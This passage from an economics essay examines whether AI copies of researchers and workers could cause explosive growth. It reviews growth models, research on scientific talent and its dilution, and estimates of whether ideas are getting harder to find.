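With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the threshold for κ is about 0.32, and each doubling of technology makes further progress 8.6 times as difficult. At κ = 0.1, each doubling also raises research effort 1,024-fold, easily enough to overcome the added difficulty. At κ = 1/3, research effort rises only eightfold, so growth slows slightly. The threshold does not depend on the size of the human population. The same condition applies in Kremer's model, where more food supports a larger population.

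Passing the threshold does not make growth explosive any time soon. The growth rate is proportional to Y^(λ−βκ), where Y is output, so we can calculate how quickly it rises. The last column below assumes that output is growing by 3% a year when copies come into general use, and leaves out any surge while society builds the first ones.

| Share relying on fixed inputs (κ) | Change in the growth rate when output doubles | Years for growth to rise from 3% to 30% |
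|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +61% | 43 |
| 0.2 | +30% | 79 |
| 0.3 | +5% | 429 |
| 0.4 | −15% | Never |

At κ = 0.3, growth accelerates in theory but would take more than four centuries to become explosive, and the model would probably stop being useful long before then.

Copying only scientists would accelerate growth much less than copying workers of every kind, because human workers would still have to turn the copied scientists' ideas into the output that pays for more scientists. Copies that could do all kinds of work would increase output both by improving technology and by adding to the workforce.

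Growth could accelerate even if machines did only part of the work. Davidson considers an economy in which machines and people both contribute to goods and research, and each receives a fixed share of income. Machines and other capital receive about 40% today. With β = 3, they would need to receive more than 75% in both goods and research for growth to accelerate. In his more general models, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If this elasticity is below 1 between capital and labour, the output of a given number of workers has a ceiling, however many machines society builds. If AI raised it above 1 in both goods and research, growth would accelerate at plausible values of β.

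### Fast growth without a research loop

Machine workers could cause explosive growth even without speeding up research. In Hanson's main model, general technology improves by 1% a year and the price of computers halves every two years, whatever happens in the economy. At first, people do all the jobs that need human intelligence, and world output grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years. Once computers can replace people, society builds as many machine workers as it can profitably employ. Output then grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. If work that only humans can do still accounts for 5% of output, perhaps because customers like being served by a person, the doubling time is 27 months.

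This growth is explosive but does not accelerate, since the rate stays at 45%. Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together to rule out runaway growth. Most of the increase comes from the assumed fall in computer prices. If prices stopped falling, his formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year with machine workers and 2.9% without them. Cheap copies would still raise the growth rate, but they would not raise it tenfold unless they kept getting cheaper.

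Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, so that producing more goods and computers makes both easier to produce. In this version, reducing the share of human labour from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and reducing it to 24% makes growth accelerate continually. He preferred his main model because it gave more conservative results. It seems implausible that a tenth of a percentage point would matter so much, so this version is probably a poor guide to when acceleration would begin.

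To show that a growth rate of 45% was not absurd, Hanson pointed to his extrapolation of past growth. Its median forecast was that the world economy would begin doubling every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the forecast was very uncertain, and no such acceleration has happened.

### Copying the whole economy

The researcher Carl Shulman relies less on formal models in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He says that when a country's population doubles, its output roughly doubles too, once people have built more factories and equipment. Japan has few natural resources per person, but its many skilled workers produce enormous wealth. If AI systems and robots could do everything that people do, doubling their number should also roughly double output. The growth rate would then depend on how quickly the machine economy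 could copy all its parts. The interview's introduction suggests this might take a few months, because some complicated organisms reproduce in days.

Shulman's argument does not require AI to be much cleverer than people. He accepts that vastly more computing power might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic. But a million times as many factories, with a million times the workers, materials and energy, would still make a million times as many goods.

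Shulman argues that computers have multiplied enormously without making growth accelerate because they have done only a small part of the economy's work. Offices once employed people to do arithmetic, and computers now do billions of times as many calculations as those people did. Output rose far less, because people still had to do nearly everything else. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. If AI is getting closer to replacing workers in general, that fraction should rise towards one or beyond, so people can test his explanation before any explosion in growth occurs.

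Shulman also estimated how far copying could go before energy ran short. Collecting 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would supply about a million watts for every person alive. A human brain uses 20 watts, so equally efficient machines could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. If each worked around the clock at $100 an hour, it would earn about $876,000 a year, and all 50,000 would earn about $44 billion. (Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion.) This is an estimate of how much mental work the energy could support, not of what people would pay for it, because skilled workers earn $100 an hour when they are scarce, and they would no longer be scarce.

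### The case in the growth models

Davidson draws these arguments together and asks whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, it would double about every 2.6 years. He argues that growth accelerates when equipment, technology and labour all increase with output, and that this would happen again if AI could replace workers.

Davidson concludes that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century more because of the demographic transition than because ideas became harder to find. In the growth models he tested, growth accelerates for values of β from 0.5 to 3 if the workforce responds to output, but is steady across the same range if the workforce grows at its own steady rate. This shows that the explanation is consistent, but it adds little evidence that the models are right, since the record of growth before 1500 is too poor to test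 them properly.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same threshold as the fixed-input model. Growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that output can buy, with technology unchanged, increases production by more than about 60% (returns to scale above 0.68, which is 1 minus 0.32). They consider this a low bar. If society could duplicate every factory, field and worker, output should double. Only inputs that it cannot duplicate would reduce the gain, and estimates of returns to scale in today's economies are well above 0.68. But those economies have plenty of room to expand, so the estimates may not apply to an economy that has begun to run out of land or energy.

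Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could accelerate without any technological progress. They put the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. They then calculated that an economy would grow by about 30% a year if it invested 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country, in digital workers and ordinary equipment.

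That result depends heavily on the assumed cost of $15,000 per worker. The brain may need ten times as much computing as assumed, and at $150,000 a worker the formula gives growth of only 6%. The cost also excludes robots. An industrial robot cost around $100,000 in the mid-2010s, and if every digital worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. Many jobs do not need a robot, and both robots and chips are likely to get cheaper, but the calculation also leaves out wear and obsolescence. If hardware and equipment lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output instead of 20% to grow at the same rate. China and some other East Asian economies have saved that much, so it is possible, but it is far from normal in the West.

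Adding workers also raises average living standards less directly than improving technology does. If the numbers of people and AI systems double and each consumes as much as before, total output doubles but nobody is better off. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that people could consume far more without any new inventions, since the richest residents of most countries already do. For that to happen, the digital workers would have to serve people, not just build more digital workers.

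Limited land and energy would eventually stop this growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that humanity uses about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches Earth and has built on about 1.5% of the habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before either ran out, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. That seems to leave enough room for explosive growth to begin. But at 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so on these assumptions growth that fast would have to end within a generation.

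### Models stretched beyond their data

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that explosive growth follows trivially from the assumptions of these models. In the simplest of them, output is proportional to capital raised to some power. If the power is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists call such an assumption a knife edge because the result depends on one exact value.

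This criticism applies more to the simplest model than to the models used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. Once research responds to output, growth accelerates for any κ from zero to 0.32, a wide range rather than a single value. But the 0.32 threshold is uncertain because it depends on estimates of λ/β from an economy where the number of researchers has never grown on this scale. The fivefold postwar rise in American researchers was only a little over two doublings, whereas a thousandfold increase would be about ten and a millionfold increase about twenty.

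The Foundation for American Innovation expects λ/β to fall towards zero as researchers multiply, barring a major technological breakthrough. If it fell from 0.32 to 0.1, growth would accelerate only if fixed inputs accounted for less than a tenth of production. Davidson uses a share of one tenth for land in some of his calculations, so a fall of that size could be enough to stop the acceleration, though nobody knows whether λ/β would fall that far. Research might also become easier in some fields as new ones opened up, but nothing in the models supports assuming that.

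The think tank also compares copied workers with migrants in Qatar, where employers can recruit so many that another worker adds very little to output. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Qatar recruits many labourers without a matching increase in managers, engineers and factories, whereas an economy that could copy every kind of worker could expand all of these together. Such an economy could not copy good laws and institutions in the same way, however, and the think tank considers those, along with technology, the main reason rich countries are rich.

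Davidson also answers critics who reject any model in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. The economist Robert Solow mocked models in which a quantity passes any bound "before Christmas". Davidson replies that every model applies within limits and that this one would fail before output became infinite. That is reasonable, but it means the model cannot show how fast growth would become before the model failed. Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but says he spent very little time on the question.

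Few economists seem to share his expectations. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI or ask about extreme outcomes, so it shows what economists expected by default rather than what they thought would happen if machines could replace workers. Davidson also cites seven tests in which the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data up to about 2014. Five found none, and the other two suggested explosive growth might arrive around 2100 if trends continued.

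Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI can replace human workers. Allowing for the possibility that such AI never arrives, he gives a chance of more than 10% by 2100 in his main text and about 30% in an appendix. Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (a probability between 33% and 66%) if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low, but warn against high confidence either way because the forecast applies the models outside the conditions in which they have worked. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year.

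## Is growth held back by a shortage of scientific talent?

The argument for copying researchers rests on the assumption that the world is short of them. People who complain of a shortage may mean that too few people do research, in which case a copy of any competent scientist would help. They may mean that too few researchers are exceptional, so society would gain much more from copying the best. Or they may mean that talented people are plentiful but schools, employers and funders fail to find them or use them well. In that case, copying would be a roundabout solution, because the same institutions would decide whom to copy and what the copies should work on.

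### Too few researchers

By UNESCO's count, the world had 1.2 full-time researchers for every thousand people in 2018, and South Korea had about 8. If the whole world matched South Korea, it would have about 60 million researchers, nearly seven times as many. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology would eventually be about 1.9 times as good as it would be otherwise. Research could therefore increase greatly without copying researchers, though this kind of increase can happen only once.

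Jones describes the possibility of bringing overlooked talent into research as finding new Einsteins. China and India each have more than a billion people, and until recently few of them had any chance of working at the frontier of research. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and only about 12% in 2016.

Spending more on research does not quickly produce more researchers, because scientists take so long to train (Williams 2015, *Scientific workforce*, MIT lecture notes). When a government raises its research budget, laboratories compete for people who are already trained, and their pay goes up. If the budget rises by 10% and pay by 4%, the budget can pay for less than 6% more researchers.

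In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared American government spending on research with the pay that scientists and engineers reported in household surveys from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Pay rose significantly when spending rose, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that studies which ignored the higher pay had overstated the effect of research spending by 30% to 50%. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, so public research displaced some private research.

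Romer (2000) argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that tax credits and grants increase the demand for scientists, but universities decide how many to train and have little reason to respond. He proposed paying universities to award more science degrees and giving graduate students fellowships they could take wherever they liked.

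With cheap copying, a larger research budget would buy more researchers, at roughly the cost of making and running the copies, instead of raising the pay of a fixed group of people. The shortage of talent is mostly a short-run obstacle, however. Over decades, higher demand draws more people into research, and the American research workforce has grown several times over since 1960, though the newcomers may not be as good as the people who were already there.

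### Too few exceptional researchers

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu estimated how much the average ability of American researchers fell as research expanded. The American Economic Review has accepted the paper, and its latest appendix dates from July 2026.

People in the model differ in three ways: how much they gain from college in general, how good they would be at research, and how good they would be at other graduate jobs. Each person first decides whether to go to college. Graduates then choose between research and other work, based on what each pays them and how much they like it. When graduate work becomes more attractive, more people go to college. If these additional graduates are less able than earlier ones, average ability falls even though no individual has become worse at research.

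Figures in the appendix imply that graduates rose from about 10% of the American labour force in 1960 to 39% in 2021, while researchers rose from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The share of graduates who went into research fell from about 8% to 6%. Researchers became a larger share of the labour force because more people graduated from college, and in the model this expansion of college accounts for almost the entire fall in ability.

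Nobody can observe ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. A profession that takes in a wider range of ability should have a wider range of earnings, and researchers' earnings did become more unequal. They also followed the same graduates from one survey to the next. Researchers about to leave the field earned about 5% less than those who stayed, after allowing for gender and race, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were less able than average. Graduates about to move into research earned about 13% more than those who stayed in other jobs.

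Researchers' average ability fell by an estimated 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. On that estimate, about two of today's researchers supply as much research effort as one did in 1960.

If so, part of the apparent hardening of ideas comes from counting weaker researchers as if they were equal to stronger ones. The earlier formula for steady growth, rearranged, gives

β/λ = growth of R ÷ growth of A

In the November 2024 version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu assumed that λ = 1, that technology grew by 1.5% a year and that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, which gives β = 1.72. They estimated in that version that researchers' ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or about 1.2% a year. Effective research effort therefore grew by only 1.4% a year, which lowers β to 0.93. With population growing by 1% a year, predicted long-run growth rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

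The exact figures are uncertain. According to the same version, the number of researchers increased more than sixfold over those 57 years, which requires growth of at least 3.1% a year rather than 2.6%. At 3.1%, β would fall from about 2.1 to 1.3. The latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* gives no revised β, only the claim that accounting for selection "can lead to substantial upward revisions" in predicted growth.

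Copying only scientists makes growth accelerate if β/λ is below 1, so growth would accelerate at 0.93, though very slowly, but not at 1.3. Both estimates are well below the 3.1 in earlier examples, which comes from a longer period and a different measure of research effort. Bloom and colleagues produced that measure by dividing research spending by the average pay of male graduates. Ekerdt and Wu object that a fall in graduates' ability also lowers their average pay, so the result is close to a headcount and misses the dilution of talent.

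The estimate's main weakness is that it attributes the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates to a wider spread of ability. Technology may also have raised pay for the most skilled, and larger markets may have enriched a few stars. If a tenth of the rise in inequality among researchers and other graduates had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would be about 45% instead of 52.6%.

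Other evidence also suggests a fall, but doesn't confirm its size. Two large surveys of young Americans began in 1979 and 1997. Those in the later survey who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied test scores than their counterparts in the earlier one, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the grant, though differences in experience could explain some of that. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002. Immigration offset at most some of the American decline. Even if every difference in pay and career between immigrants and other workers reflected ability, the fall since 1970 would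 be 32% rather than 38%.

Copying avoids this dilution because the millionth copy is as able as the first, whereas recruiting another million people means going further down the distribution of ability. In the distribution that Ekerdt and Wu estimated in 2024, someone who ranks in the top one in a thousand for general ability is about 11 times as productive as the average graduate. A million copies of that person would supply as much effort as about 11 million average graduates, who would outnumber all the world's researchers. This calculation relies heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, since surveys record the highest earnings poorly. It also assumes that ability adds up, so that eleven ordinary scientists equal one outstanding one. Some discoveries may be beyond any number of ordinary scientists, in which case copying the best would be worth more than the calculation suggests.

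### When scientists die, flee or arrive

A few historical events serve as rough natural experiments on what happens when a field suddenly loses or gains talented people. The largest began in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics. More than a tenth of Germany's physicists and chemists lost their posts, along with nearly a fifth of its mathematicians. Some departments lost over half their staff and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the departments' productivity.

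*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals on these departments with those of later Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted for decades. Losing a star scientist was especially harmful because stars had attracted other good scientists to the department.

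In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2012) found no sign that star scientists make their colleagues more productive. German physicists, chemists and mathematicians who lost their best colleagues published about as much as those whose colleagues stayed. The departments' output fell because they lost good scientists and could not attract equally good replacements, a loss that copies could make up.

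Some of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patents in the émigrés' specialities with patents in the specialities of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from new people entering those fields, rather than from established inventors becoming more productive. The émigrés brought knowledge that Americans lacked and could learn from them, whereas copies of a chemist who already works in America would not arrive with knowledge new to the country.

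The outcome was very different in mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West and were strong in different branches. More than 300 of them settled in the United States after 1992. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet specialities to those whose work did not.

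American mathematicians who faced competition from Soviet émigrés became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly successful paper. The émigrés' work roughly made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

A likely reason is that American universities did not create many more jobs for mathematicians, and journals did not print many more pages, so the Soviet mathematicians took places that Americans would otherwise have held. Chemists could expand their field more easily, because companies could hire more of them and the patent office did not limit the number of patents. Copied mathematicians would not need professorships, so the Soviet case probably exaggerates how much they would crowd out other people's research. But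 somebody would still have to read and check their papers. If a society added many mathematicians without adding referees, journals or research posts, it could repeat the American result on a larger scale.

The deaths of eminent scientists show that they can both help and hinder other researchers. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010, *Superstar Extinction*) studied 112 leading life scientists who died while still active. Their coauthors' quality-adjusted publication output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss did not depend mainly on how close the coauthors had lived or worked to the star, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing practical help.

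In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) compared the specialities of 452 star life scientists who died prematurely with similar specialities whose stars lived on. After a death, the star's collaborators published far fewer articles in the speciality, while everybody else published 8.6% more on average. Many of the additional articles came from people who had not worked in the speciality before, and a disproportionate number of these articles became highly cited.

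Few of the stars had controlled a journal or a funding committee. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, and that tight networks of collaborators sometimes kept them out even after the star died. If one living star can deter outsiders, a hundred thousand copies who share the star's opinions could deter many more. The study suggests that copying several scientists who disagree would be wiser than copying one, because their disagreement would keep λ from falling as far. It doesn't show that the field would have been better off without the star altogether, because the newcomers could use everything the star had discovered.

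### Talent that nobody finds

Many of the most able people never get as far as going to college and considering research, although Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that they were already likely to do so. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and traced many of them back to childhood. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes.

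Some of this gap might reflect early differences in ability. Bell and colleagues had school test scores for children in New York City, and mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families. Among children with the very best scores, those from richer families were still much more likely to become inventors.

Contact with inventors seems to explain part of the remainder. Children who grew up in places with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, and they tended to invent in the same kind of technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a given technology if they had grown up near women who did, but the number of male inventors nearby made no difference. A general advantage of growing up in a prosperous city would not produce such a specific pattern.

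If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a fourfold increase in inventors worldwide would eventually make technology about 1.6 times as good. This is an upper estimate, because some of the gap in invention rates may reflect differences in what people want to do. The increase would not require copying people, though, and much of it might come from cheap measures such as internships and mentoring.

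These findings also weaken the case that expanding the research workforce must lower its average ability. If a bright child never becomes an inventor because she has never met one, recruiting her raises the average. Bell and colleagues found that inventors from under-represented groups produced work of about the same quality as other inventors. The fall in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu measured may therefore have resulted as much from the way America expanded research, by sending more people to college, as from a limited supply of talent.

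Institutions also misjudge people who are already scientists. Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Measuring Science*, studied the first database of scientific citations, which covered only certain journals and years, so other universities could see some of a scientist's citations but not others. The visible citations were better than the hidden ones at predicting where scientists ended up working, and highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments benefited especially. Distant universities had overlooked these scientists before the database existed, even though their work was just as good then.

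Funders may make larger mistakes in how they divide resources among researchers. Myers and Tham asked academic researchers what they would give up to get more money, time or other resources for their work, and used the answers to infer how productive each researcher expected to be. They found that productivity was extremely uneven and that moving resources to more productive researchers could bring very large gains. The method depends on researchers judging their own prospects well, and overconfident researchers may not.

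Copying makes mistakes in identifying talent more serious. A university that overlooks a brilliant applicant loses one scientist, but a company that copies a mediocre chemist could pay for 100,000 of them while better chemists remain undiscovered. However, the company needs to find only one excellent chemist to copy, and it could test a few copies before paying for the rest.

### What a genius is for

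If geniuses are scarce, somebody has to decide which problems they work on. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) modelled that decision and how it would change if AI made genius abundant.

The model's idea of a genius comes from a story about von Neumann. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to work out how far the fly travels is to use the time, since the cyclists meet after an hour and the fly must therefore cover 15 miles. Von Neumann gave the answer at once, but said that he had added up the infinite series of ever shorter flights. In the model, a routine worker applies what people already know, while a genius can work out an answer from scratch.

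The model places questions along a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. A routine worker guesses that the answer to a nearby question is similar. The guess gets worse with distance d, and the value of the work is

1 − d/q

where q is the distance at which guessing becomes useless. A genius can answer any question exactly, but the effort increases with the square of the distance, so the net value is

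1 − ηd²

Here η measures how hard it is to think further from what people know (it is unrelated to the rate of population decline in the earlier formula). An AI genius works the same way but may have a higher η. The table uses q = 0.4, η = 2 for a human genius and η = 3 for an AI genius.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius | Gain from using a human genius instead of a routine worker | Gain from using a human genius instead of an AI genius |
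|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When geniuses are scarce, a manager should assign them to questions at a distance of about 0.4, where routine workers stop being useful. Routine workers do nearly as well on easier questions, and harder ones take a genius too much effort per answer. If thinking takes enough effort, geniuses should instead work slightly inside the routine workers' range. Many of the most distant questions go unanswered.

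Abundant AI geniuses change this in two stages. At first, organisations leave routine workers where they are. AI answers the questions nobody had time for and most of those human geniuses were answering. The human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later, managers reassign everybody, and AI replaces routine workers wherever it gives better answers. If an AI genius is as good as a human one, the last column is zero everywhere and it no longer matters who does what.

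The complete replacement of routine workers is close to an assumption of the model. It happens whenever the AI's η is no more than 1/q². Agrawal and colleagues assume that q is less than a half, so 1/q² is above 4. Any AI that can add value at every distance has an η of 4 or less, so it always meets this condition. The model also leaves out wages and computing costs. With these included, a routine worker who gives a slightly worse answer for much less money could keep the job.

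With the numbers in the table, unlimited AI geniuses would raise the average value of an answer from 0.40, when only routine workers are available, to 0.75. More copies would add nothing, because every question would already have an AI to answer it. In the model, each answer helps only with its own question, and nobody can build on it. If people could build on earlier answers, each one would make nearby questions easier and allow more distant ones to be answered. The gain from unlimited AI geniuses would then depend on how quickly the remaining questions became harder.

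## Whether new ideas become too hard to find

Economists measure how quickly ideas become harder to find by comparing a field's progress with the research effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known such comparison, found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The β of 3.1 in the earlier examples comes from the paper's figures for the whole American economy.

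Whether growth accelerates even as ideas get harder to find depends on what the copies do. If they do only research, growth accelerates only when β is below λ. If they do every kind of work and fixed inputs account for a tenth of production, growth can accelerate even when β is almost ten times λ.

### Counting effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a field's percentage growth divided by its number of effective researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by male graduates' average pay. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The money could hire 1,000 scientists in both years, so the industry has 1,000 effective researchers, even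 if half the money goes on equipment and only 500 scientists work there.

Dividing research spending by pay matters because spending rises as a country gets richer. Without this step, research would appear to become less productive even if a fixed number of scientists kept producing steady growth. Dividing by pay also gives less weight to weaker researchers, who earn less, but it doesn't account for any fall in the average ability of graduates as a whole.

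Because the measure includes spending on equipment, a million copied chemists without laboratories would be far fewer than a million effective researchers.

### Results by field

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated β for chips, crops, companies and the whole economy. They assumed λ = 1, so β is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the annual growth of the technology. For chips, that is 6.8% ÷ 35%, or about 0.2.

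| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Companies' sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
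| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

The published article lowered the last figure to 3.1. At the rate in the table, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep productivity growing at the same pace.

The 18-fold rise in research effort on chips depends on whose research is counted. Effort rose 8-fold under the narrowest definition that covers the whole industry. It rose 352-fold for Intel and AMD alone, but that figure means little because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

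Research productivity has also fallen in medicine, but not steadily. American drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until a late rise. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But research productivity in cancer had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder, a pattern that a single constant β cannot describe.

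The whole economy has also needed more and more research for each unit of growth. That growth includes gains from new kinds of technology, which some critics argue are the main source of progress, rather than improvements to old ones. Clancy illustrates their argument with the example that people invented cars rather than breeding faster horses. Companies can also move into new products when old ones stop improving, but fewer than 5% of the companies that Bloom and colleagues studied had roughly constant research productivity.

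### Why β differs between fields

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Demand for better chips grew so quickly that companies kept multiplying their researchers, and each round of progress made the next somewhat harder. Their research increased chip density by 35% a year, while productivity in the whole economy grew about 1.5% a year.

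The difference between fields is probably partly physical. A transistor could shrink for decades before its parts approached the size of atoms, while an acre of corn receives only so much sunlight. The difference also depends on what is measured. Halving the width of a transistor quadruples the number that fit on a chip, so if Bloom and colleagues had measured width instead of density, progress would have been half as fast in percentage terms and β would have been 0.4. A β for chip density is therefore a poor guide to how output would respond to more research. Taken literally, it implies that ten times as many chip researchers would eventually make chips 100,000 times as dense. According to Clancy, few experts expect density to keep doubling even at its old pace. Output would also rise far less than density.

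The estimate of β for corn depends heavily on which research is counted as the input. Clancy notes that total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. Yield growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year. When constant research produces constant absolute gains, β is exactly 1. Bloom and colleagues counted only research on corn seed and estimated β at 7.2.

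The same example explains much of the disagreement over whether ideas are getting harder to find. Critics say they are not if the same number of researchers can keep adding the same number of bushels each year, so they require a β above 1. Bloom and colleagues count any β above zero, because steady growth in living standards requires steady percentage gains. The economy-wide β of 3.1 meets both definitions, since each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers adds less than a quarter as much as before, even in absolute terms.

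For software, β seems to be around 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its developers steadily cut the computing needed to reach a given playing strength, with a sudden drop in 2020 when they added a neural network. Comparing these savings with the research effort gives λ/β of about 0.83, or β = 1.2 if λ = 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a typical λ/β of 1.25 for several kinds of software, or β = 0.8 if λ = 1, but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter that represents hardening.

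Estimates for AI software are even less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of given ability. These range from a 1.5-fold reduction a year for small models to a tenfold reduction a year when all kinds of improvement are included. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort tripled each year, β would be 2.7 under the slowest estimate of progress and 0.5 under the fastest.

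That calculation also treats staff and chips as interchangeable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power grew very fast over the same years, so some of the gains that researchers seem to have produced may have come from larger experiments. Existing estimates cover the efficiency of training AI models but not of running them. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.

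Fields can also make one another's research easier, which a β for a single field doesn't capture. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback loop in a model of AI progress.

### How reliable is the economy-wide estimate?

Between 1948 and 2014, American research effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β/λ of 3.7, a little above the published figure. The ratio equals β only if λ is 1.

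β and λ are nearly impossible to estimate separately with these data, because research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are worth only about three for telling β from λ. When they estimated both at once, they got β = 5.4 and λ = 1.3, with standard errors of 2.5 and 0.8. The ratio of β to λ is much more stable, at about 4, once they exclude cases in which extra researchers slow progress.

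They also could not statistically rule out λ = 0, which would mean that researchers had no effect on American productivity. The p-value was 0.13, so if there were no effect, a link at least this strong would still turn up about one time in eight. It would be odd to conclude that research does nothing, but the belief that it matters has to rest on other evidence. Some of that evidence is good, such as the lasting fall in German departments' output after the Nazi dismissals, but it doesn't give a value for β.

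Productivity is also a poor measure of ideas. Economists calculate it as the part of output growth they cannot attribute to labour and capital, so any error in measuring these quantities affects the result. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, though technology presumably did not get worse. The problem is greater elsewhere. One set of estimates shows Chinese productivity growing by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004, while another, using different figures for output, shows almost no growth.

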